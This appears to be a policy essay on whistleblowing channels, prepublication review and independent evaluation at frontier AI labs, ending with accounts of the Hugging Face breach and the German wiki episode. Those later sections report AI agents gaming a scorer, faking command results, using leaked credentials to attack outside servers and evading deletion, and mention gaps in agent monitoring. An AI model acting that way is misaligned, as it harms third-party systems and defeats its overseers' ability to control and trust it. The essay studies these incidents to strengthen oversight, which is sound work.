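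A better rule would require any executive who rejects a safety warning to write down the reason. Both the warning and the reason would go to the board's safety committee within a week. Executives might find this tedious, and some staff would appeal routine decisions. The company could limit the rule to warnings about models near a danger threshold in its published framework.

### Choosing a recipient

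No single recipient is best for every stage of a report.

| Recipient | Access to hazardous detail | Power to act | Independence from managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal compliance office | Good, on company systems | Can investigate; rarely able to stop a launch | Weak if it answers to executives |
| Board safety committee | Good, with a technical adviser | Can overrule executives | Good for complaints about managers; weaker for complaints about the chief executive |
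| Ombudsman | Only if the company clears them | Can advise and mediate | Good with a fixed term and a separate budget |
| Government office with secure handling | Good, if it has cleared specialists | Depends on the law | Strong |
| Outside legal service | Should not hold working attacks | Can advise, and file a complaint | Strong |

An internal office can check a claim fastest because it can open the company's records. But Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that a company that polices itself will share only what it wants to. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for stronger channels, but the emails at OpenAI support his concern. AIWI also cites research finding that more than 90 percent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Most people probably tell their employer first, so this doesn't prove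 that internal reporting is more dangerous, but it does mean that employees should get legal advice before reporting internally, as well as before going outside.

An ombudsman is a neutral official who hears concerns in confidence and tries to resolve them informally. This suits a researcher who isn't sure whether she has seen a real problem. It works poorly for urgent dangers, because telling an ombudsman usually doesn't count as notifying the company and therefore doesn't oblige anyone to act.

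Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, offers an encrypted "safe" where workers can leave an account of what they have seen. Its lawyers can look for other people who describe the same problem. This could partly offset compartmentalization, which keeps colleagues from comparing their concerns. But a match requires at least two people to use the service, and a collection of secrets from many companies would attract spies, so staff should describe the danger without the method behind it. Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI, lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

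American AI staff most clearly lack a government office like the NRC to report to, with specialists who can read a working attack and the power to act on it. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports to the attorney general from California's public records law. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict companies' own risk assessments to people who need to know, but it doesn't require the attorney general's office to do the same with employee reports. The attorney general may also pass those reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets.

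### A skipped biology test, from first concern to regulator

The safety engineer writes her memo 21 days before the launch, and the usual deadlines are too slow for her. If she reported that day, her first monthly update under SB 53 could come about nine days after the launch, and the directors might not see her report for another two months. Even the intelligence agencies' deadlines, 14 days plus seven, would expire on launch day. A company needs a faster schedule for any report about a model it is about to release.

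| Days before launch | Recipient | Detail she or the reviewer adds | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Her own lawyer | A required biology test did not take place, and a manager had the team record it as done | Advise her the same day on which laws protect her |
| 20 | Compliance, with an automatic copy to the reviewer who reports to the board | The test's name, the date of the false record, the manager's name and the location of the computer logs | Acknowledge within a day, preserve the logs and keep the manager away from the case |
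| 17 | The reviewer | The score of 78 percent against the threshold of 70, and the kind of request that gets past the filter | Check within two days whether the test ran |
| 15 | The board's safety committee | The reviewer's finding and the launch date | Order the test or delay the launch within three days, with written reasons |
| 12 | The attorney general | The part of the published safety framework that the company violated, and the board's answer | Name an official who can receive secret material |
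| 9 | A specialist chosen by that official | The working examples | Confirm the danger before launch |

Compliance gets the manager's name early so it can keep the report away from him. The working examples of how to defeat the filter come last because nobody before the specialist needs them to decide what to do. The reviewer can prove from the logs that the test never ran, and the board can order a test without seeing the examples.

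The engineer should deliver the examples on an encrypted drive or show them to the specialist on a secure computer, rather than post them in the company's chat system. A researcher at the security firm Hacktron said in 2026 that a flaw his team had found could have given him full access to OpenAI's Slack messages, according to 凤凰网.

Anonymity will give her limited protection, since only five people on the team knew about the skipped test. Compliance can make her harder to identify by having the reviewer check the logs of several recent tests at once. Her lawyer should keep a dated copy of the report, without the examples, in case the company later denies receiving it.

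She doesn't have to go in this order. As a covered employee she can write to the attorney general on the first day, and she should if she expects the manager to destroy the logs. She could also use the European AI Office's online reporting tool if the company sells the model in Europe, though California law doesn't clearly protect a report to a foreign agency.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, but SB 53 doesn't expressly allow the office to block a launch, so the board remains the best hope of stopping one in time. The skipped test doesn't trigger the company's duty to report incidents, because nobody has been hurt. If the company later discovers a critical safety incident, it must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death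 or serious injury. From January 2027, companies covered by New York's RAISE Act must report within 72 hours, according to Kodama and Chen.

The first stages take only a few hours of a reviewer's time, and the launch is at risk only if the reviewer finds support for the employee's claim in the logs. This should reassure executives who worry that one mistaken employee could delay a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the reviewer finds that the test did run, he should explain this to the employee in writing and let her dispute the finding before a panel like the NRC's. If it didn't, the board can still run it in the remaining two weeks. A model that passes can launch on the 14th, though compliance will still have to deal with the manager who ordered the false record.

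## Reviewing papers and public statements before release

Nobody can recall a paper or a social media post once it is public, whereas a report to a regulator goes to a few people who can keep it secure. The argument for prepublication review is that someone who knows the organization's secrets can catch one that the writer missed. But the same reviewer can also hold back criticism, a problem US intelligence agencies have had for decades, and the writer may be unable to tell whether a change was made to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

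### A duty for life

A CIA recruit signs a lifelong agreement to let the agency review anything she writes about intelligence, including novels and speeches, before she shows it to a publisher or co-author. A board looks for classified information, consults other agencies whose secrets may be involved, and tells her which passages to cut or reword. She can appeal within the agency and then go to court. While she works there, the CIA can also object to writing that would interfere with its work, but after she leaves, it is supposed to remove only classified passages.

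Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst who had worked in Saigon, believed the agency had abandoned many of its Vietnamese helpers when the city fell in 1975. He published a book about it in 1977 without submitting the manuscript to the agency for review. The government did not contend that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled by six votes to three that he had broken his duty to the agency, and made him hand over everything he had earned from the book, about $140,000.

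The majority reasoned that a former officer can't judge alone what is harmless, since the agency may know that a detail points to a source. That is true, and it applies to AI researchers too. But Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the agreement existed to protect classified information, not to let the CIA censor criticism. The penalty also did not depend on harm, so it was the same whether an author revealed dozens of secrets or none.

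Five former officials challenged the government's prepublication review system in 2019, in the case that became *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the agencies' rules were too vague to follow and gave reviewers too much discretion. One of them, Mark Fallon, was a former Navy investigator who had opposed the abuse of prisoners at Guantánamo. He waited about eight months for the Defense Department to review his book and got it back with 113 redactions. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited about 11 months. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the system as a reasonable way to protect secrets, relying heavily on *Snepp*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

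The officials based their case on the First Amendment, which restricts the government, not private employers. AI company staff therefore can't make the First Amendment arguments that failed in *Edgar*, and have to rely on their contracts and on labor and whistleblower law.

### Delay, vagueness and favoritism

The agencies blame delays mainly on volume. The CIA's reviewers handled roughly 1,000 pages a year in the 1970s and about 150,000 by 2014. That growth explains the delays, but an agency that requires review can hire enough reviewers to keep up.

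Vague standards are harder to excuse. In 2011, before Ali Soufan, a former FBI interrogator, published a memoir critical of the CIA's brutal interrogations, the agency demanded many cuts, including words from his public testimony to the Senate. A CIA spokeswoman said it was ridiculous to suggest that the agency had made the demands because it disliked the content, and that public information may still be classified. She was right about the law on the second point, since official confirmation can be revealing, as it was in the *Progressive* case. But that reasoning makes little sense for a witness's own words at a televised hearing. In 2020 the CIA let Soufan restore most of the text.

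Former officials also complain that reviewers favor senior authors and friendly ones. According to the *Washington Post*, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, let his publisher start work on his memoir before the agency had cleared it. The government had sued Snepp for his earnings, but it didn't sue Panetta. The cases differ because the CIA eventually cleared Panetta's book, but a junior officer who did what Panetta did would risk a lawsuit.

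Politics can enter the review. In April 2020, after months of edits, a career official at the National Security Council concluded that the memoir of John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then began a second review, and the White House said the book still contained classified information. Bolton published anyway. The judge who refused to stop the sale thought Bolton had probably exposed classified information, so the second review may have been right. But outsiders had good reason to doubt it, because the reviewer was an appointee of the president Bolton criticized.

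### The bird flu papers

Reviewers of scientific work must also consider that other scientists need the methods to check and use a result. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

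The two teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

The board could only ask for details to be withheld, because Reagan's 1985 directive on open research still applied and the government had not classified the work. *Science* wanted the government to create a way to give the missing details to researchers who needed them, for instance to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. Officials never managed to create one, which would have required them to choose recipients across dozens of countries, trust each laboratory to keep the text secret, and deal with export controls and public-records law. Countries where the virus was circulating had supplied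 samples to researchers and had a strong claim to see the results. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board reversed itself in March after reading revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish the main parts of Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air did not die, so the virus seemed less dangerous than the board had feared. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favor publication. Both papers appeared in full by June.

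The board sensibly divided the papers into conclusions for everyone and methods for a few people, but there was no way to get the methods to those people. A company that cuts a working attack from a paper should know who will receive its details privately, such as other developers whose models have the same weakness. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, which gives AI companies a start that the virologists lacked.

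The request also came too late. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board made its advice public. And any competent virologist could tell from the conclusions alone that the experiment could succeed. If a conclusion is dangerous on its own, removing the methods won't make it safe, and the reviewer has to decide whether to publish at all.

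### How AI companies review research

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, particularly on generative AI. According to current and former researchers, the company held "strategic" papers for six months and required authors to convince several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. One researcher said the company had stopped work that compared Google's Gemini model unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google DeepMind responded that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field.

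The six-month delay is defensible for a new training method. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it. A fixed delay is also better than an open-ended one. Withholding an unflattering comparison of finished products protects only the company's reputation. The evidence that this happened comes from an anonymous account.

A review can go badly when the author doesn't know who is objecting, as one did at Google in 2020. Managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She first heard the objections when a manager read them to her from a confidential document, and she asked who had written them. Google refused her conditions for staying and said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean,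 then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that reviewers needed two weeks but had received it only a day before its deadline. Those are respectable reasons, but Google would have been more convincing if it had given them to her in writing at the start.

Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI that advised on preparing for highly capable AI, complained when he left in October 2024 of increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). His complaint is more persuasive because he accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's. OpenAI wished him well and said it was excited to follow his work, but did not address the limits in its statement. Meyer also recalled that Altman had earlier berated Helen Toner, then a board member, over a paper that implicitly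 criticized the company.

The later dispute over economics research involved no dangerous technology. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to American Bazaar, he wrote in an internal message that he was frustrated by the company's growing hesitancy to publish research critical of AI use. *WIRED* reported the dispute that December and quoted a reply to staff from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who argued that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as a company putting AI into the world, also had to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work, including on possible disruption.

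Kwon had a point. Readers treat a paper with OpenAI's name on it as partly the company's own statement, and no company has to fund every study its staff propose. But an estimate of how many jobs AI will replace is rarely a trade secret and doesn't help an attacker. If the company dislikes the conclusion, it can ask the authors to add a disclaimer, or it can publish a reply.

Neither company appears to have announced looser rules for research papers in 2026. What staff said publicly under their own names changed more visibly that year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

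### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had researched model training at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people had seen the posts within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI and a new select committee, though Republican leaders showed little urgency.

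Coxon's posts do not appear to have revealed any confidential fact. He acknowledged that he was not exposing secrets about what industry leaders believe, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. The closest he came was writing that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He named nobody and described no model, method or incident. He said in a later interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An investigator would have found little to check in his warning because it was about where the race would lead.

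Anthropic defended itself in general terms. A spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In its reported statements, Anthropic did not accuse Coxon of breaking confidentiality. Days later, chief executive Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

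Current staff went further than Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) rightly observed that this was not a leak in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that he was posting in a personal capacity, as Nolan reported.

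A communications team would have had good reason to stop these posts, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Securities law restricts how a company promotes its shares before a sale, so lawyers should review official statements at such a time. But a researcher's statement that the product might kill everyone does little to promote the shares. A security reviewer could have cleared all the posts in a few minutes.

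| Statement | Kind | What a reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Coxon) | Opinion | Nothing; it needs no review |
| Executives express fear in private (Coxon) | Unattributed account of conversations | Nothing, unless it identifies someone who spoke in confidence |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | Fact about the company that helps no attacker | Clear it |
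| A new model is less safe than a rival's (hypothetical) | Research finding | Clear the finding; check the examples for hazardous detail |
| How a new training method works (hypothetical) | Trade secret | Hold it until a stated date |
| A prompt that defeats a biology filter (hypothetical) | Hazardous capability information | Remove it and send it to people who can fix the filter |

The size of the audience shouldn't change any of these answers. Wide reach doesn't make an opinion secret, just as it doesn't make a claim more credible, as Lichtenberg noted.

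### A review procedure

A company could adopt these rules for its staff:

Employees, including executives, should have to submit a paper, talk or post for review only if it describes the company's unpublished technical work. They should not need approval for opinions, public facts, working conditions, or reports to a regulator or any other recipient their contract allows. If a project is likely to produce dangerous detail, they should tell the review office when they start. The reviewer may remove only model weights, hazardous capability information, trade secrets, and personal or customer data, and must give a written reason and an end date for each cut. Embarrassment, tone and disagreement with the conclusions are not valid reasons. The reviewer must answer within 14 days for a paper and two days for a short statement, and an employee who hears nothing may publish. If the reviewer has warned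 in writing that a passage is hazardous, the employee must hold back only that passage until the head of security decides, which must happen within another week. The reviewer should report to the board's safety committee. Communications and product teams may advise but cannot block publication. Employees may appeal to a panel of three people who did not work on the product, one of whom the employee chooses, and the panel must answer in writing within ten days. The reviewer should offer removed safety findings to people who can use them and store them securely.

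Each part answers a failure in one of the earlier disputes.

| Part | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Narrow duty to submit | Snepp lost his earnings over a book in which the government alleged no secrets |
| Early notice | Fouchier had presented his work before the board asked for cuts |
| Written grounds | Gebru's manager read her the objections from a confidential document |
| Deadline | Goodman waited about 11 months |
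| Independent reviewer | A political appointee reopened the review of Bolton's book |
| Appeal | Authors unhappy with an agency's final answer had to go to court |
| Route for removed detail | Officials had no way to share the bird flu methods |
| Same rules for executives | Panetta's publisher started work before the CIA had cleared his book |

Security staff will object most to publishing papers by default when a reviewer doesn't reply, because an overworked reviewer could miss a dangerous passage. That risk is real, but without the default a company can suppress a paper by ignoring it. The early notice reduces the risk, since the office will know which papers to read first. Product teams can fairly object that a reviewer from outside may not recognize a valuable trade secret. They can point out the secret, and the reviewer can delay its publication for six months, as Google DeepMind reportedly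 did, while releasing any safety finding that doesn't reveal it.

Authors may also misjudge which of their posts describe technical work. A reviewer who answers quick questions within an hour would prevent most of these mistakes. A company shouldn't punish an honest mistake that revealed no secret.

Suppose the safety engineer writes a paper, some weeks after the launch, on the disguised requests that got past her company's filter. She submits it on the 1st of the month. By the 15th, the reviewer clears her account of the weakness and of how often the requests succeeded, but holds back the working examples until every version in use has the fix. The communications team asks her to drop a sentence saying that the company skipped its final test. She declines, and the reviewer has no grounds to remove the sentence. If she thinks one of the withheld examples is too old to be dangerous, she can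 appeal and have an answer by the 25th.

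## Letting outsiders check safety claims

Suppose the company responds to the engineer's paper by saying it did run the final biology test. Readers can't tell who is right, because the proof is in logs that also contain the model's answers to dangerous questions. The company can't publish those logs, but it can let an outsider read all of them and report whether the test was run.

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives independent evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. Financial audits are similar, in that an auditor reads a company's private books and publishes a short opinion on whether its public accounts are fair.

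An outside evaluator's conclusion about a safety claim deserves trust only if the evaluator is competent, independent and able to see the relevant records. Readers also need to know what the company removed before publication.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each AI agent worked in its own isolated environment, with instructions to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs.

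Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, one began leaving messages in a shared store of software packages, which about 1,200 agents eventually used as a message board. They wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. One agent found working Hugging Face login details on the open internet, and from July 11 about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face's servers. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21 and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

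### Six days inside OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

The extra visits gave the team much better evidence. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it received 1,196, some of them duplicates, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether this set was complete, the team drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators could also test one record against another in this way instead of relying on the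 company's word.

OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board and let the team question nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The team had to request data instead of retrieving it directly, and it could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

The report, published on August 26, described how agents organized the attack and tried to disguise their cheating. At least 96 transcripts contained faked command results, all of them small tests. Greenblatt (2026) added in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, rather than the scorer.

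OpenAI published its own account of the breach, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which drew partly on the outside investigation. METR had not seen that account beforehand, and checking it was outside the agreed scope. The independent report therefore does not confirm OpenAI's, although a reader who finds both could easily assume that it does.

Critics thought the team was too small and its terms too narrow. The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded whether the breach was part of a pattern, how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company investigated. It also covered only June 26 to July 13. The activities leading up to the breach had begun in May, according to Fortune (2026), and agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

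OpenAI had some reason to limit the task, since its own investigation was unfinished and three people can't answer everything in six days. But a regulator would probably ask the excluded questions first. An honest evaluator can answer every question a company chooses and still miss the main problem.

The team also depended on AI to read the evidence. Even if the average transcript were a million tokens (word fragments), one person reading all 1,300 without a break would need about seven years. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's computers, could have given a second reading without sending any secrets to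 a competitor.

### Reviews in which the hidden evidence mattered

An outside reviewer can add to what the public knows about a company's safety even when most of the evidence stays secret. On October 20 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

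In the November review, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

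METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers can still examine the benchmark scores. METR estimated from these scores that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers who want a firmer answer have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

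Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its staff nor Anthropic's was sure how to combine them.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

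The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it omitted an important doubt. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

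In both reviews, the unpublished material was more worrying than the public version. Two cases from one company don't establish a rule, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for each cut. But readers should want to know whether the missing evidence supports or weakens the company's safety claims, and only someone who has seen it can tell them.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, also from October, raises a different problem because its findings could help an agent escape oversight. METR disclosed that the monitoring system OpenAI used in July had gaps, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs when the testing began. The public needs to know that much to judge the company's assurances. A detailed method for exploiting a gap should stay private until the company has closed it.

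### Who decides what to cut

The two companies gave METR similar terms.

| Term | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the company could cut | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |
| Ground | Intellectual property, in the cuts METR explained | Confidential information that could speed up other developers |
| What METR could tell readers | Where cuts occurred, in wording both sides accepted, and whether any important cut remained undescribed | Whether Anthropic had made cuts, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
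| What readers lost | Some figures, details of the main model's training, and all but 30 quotations of agents' raw reasoning | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's right to tell readers that important evidence is missing is valuable because, without it, the November assessment would have seemed to rest on benchmark scores alone. But neither set of published terms expressly lets the evaluator say that a cut was unjustified.

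*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). A company with this power can weaken a report considerably by removing evidence, even if it can't block publication.

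Readers may also assume that an evaluator has approved the cuts when it hasn't. METR saw drafts with and without the redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and judged the cuts justified on balance. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February 2026 report, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

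Under a better procedure, the evaluator would first write its full report, including its conclusion, and give it to the company and its board. The company then has ten working days to propose cuts, passage by passage. It must justify each cut on one of a few grounds, such as a trade secret or a danger to public safety, but not embarrassment. The evaluator can accept a cut, offer vaguer wording or object. If they still disagree, the passage stays out, but the evaluator may tell readers that it objected. The company may point out factual errors but may not edit the conclusion.

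If an evaluator examined the engineer's company under these rules, its public report might carry this notice:

> The company removed two passages. The first, removed for public safety, contains working examples of a way past the biology filter. We agree with that cut, but the passage makes the safeguards look weaker than the public text does. The second, removed as a trade secret, describes a training method. We think publishing a summary of it would have been safe. Neither passage affects our conclusion that the company did not run its final biology test.

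A company could object that even a notice that something was redacted can reveal information. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without disclosing what it had agreed to hide. If the notice mentions a new training method, for example, a rival would learn that the method exists. The evaluator can use a vaguer description, such as "a technical detail", as long as the evaluator still tells readers how the missing passage affects the conclusion.

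### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't require any outside evaluation, so a developer can comply by stating that no outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

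Under the act, a company may cut information from the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. No outsider routinely compares the two versions, but if a company cuts too much, the original is evidence of that, and the attorney general could demand it in a lawsuit.

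SB 53 requires companies to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. In Europe, specific deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice, but the AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

| Event under the EU Code of Practice | Deadline for a first report to the AI Office |
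|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Whether a company must report an event like the breach at Hugging Face depends heavily on SB 53's definitions. The breach caused no known death or injury and far less than a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents faked some results in their transcripts, but OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer and that the fakes were trivial. A cautious company would report such an event anyway, but a court might not find that the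 law required it to.

The European category for cybersecurity breaches fits the event much better. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and OpenAI described the main model as an internal prototype not intended for release. The case for exempting GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker because it was already on sale.

The Code also gives the AI Office a role like that of a trusted evaluator. Companies that signed it send the office unredacted frameworks and model reports, except where national security law requires redactions. They may publish shorter versions, so the public depends on the office to notice when one is misleading.

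### The German wiki

A few weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to Willison, agents began posting lists of links there on May 24. A moderator cleaned up the pages on June 2. In the week from June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed someone deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ". The activity stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, except for a last burst on July 1 and 2.

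OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. If the company did shut the agents down on June 22, it kept quiet for about 11 weeks, including the whole METR investigation. No one could have expected the investigators to find the wiki, because most of the activity came before June 26 and their agreement excluded the question of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. Their report did mention in a footnote that OpenAI researchers had described improvised message boards going back to May.

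OpenAI responded that the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing misalignment, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. That is a fair point about public announcements, since a company that reports every odd event may look worse than one that reports nothing. But OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to tell the wiki's moderator where the spam was coming from.

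The legal deadlines would probably not have helped, because nobody was hurt and a flood of edits on a disused wiki is hard to describe as a serious breach or a catastrophic risk. The episode was still a useful warning, because agents had already used an outside website to communicate and cheat on tests. If OpenAI had announced it in June, other companies that host public content would have had some reason to watch for the same behavior before July 11.

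The law should therefore require a report whenever a developer learns that its model has acted without permission on someone else's system, even if no one was harmed. The developer would notify the system's owner within a few days and the state within 15 days, and could group minor cases into a quarterly public summary. This could produce many reports, since OpenAI eventually alerted more than 100 organizations. A high number of cases would give the public more reason to know about them, though companies may complain about the volume.

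### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

METR can enter a lab only if the company agrees, and the best evidence that this matters is a footnote in its own report, where METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with companies. Its researchers knew that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the influence, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

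Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR also refuses payment, though it accepts free computing credits. Companies have more influence over evaluators through access than through money, because an evaluator without access has nothing to report. An evaluator can also lose its contacts at a company, as METR did when OpenAI dismissed the employee it worked with.

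The best answer to this objection is that METR's criticism of Anthropic evidently didn't end their relationship. In May 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR 2026). Anthropic gave METR access again in August, and in October it gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees. But this is only one company, and it was preparing to sell shares and had reason to look open. A developer that expects a damaging report can choose not to invite outside evaluators.

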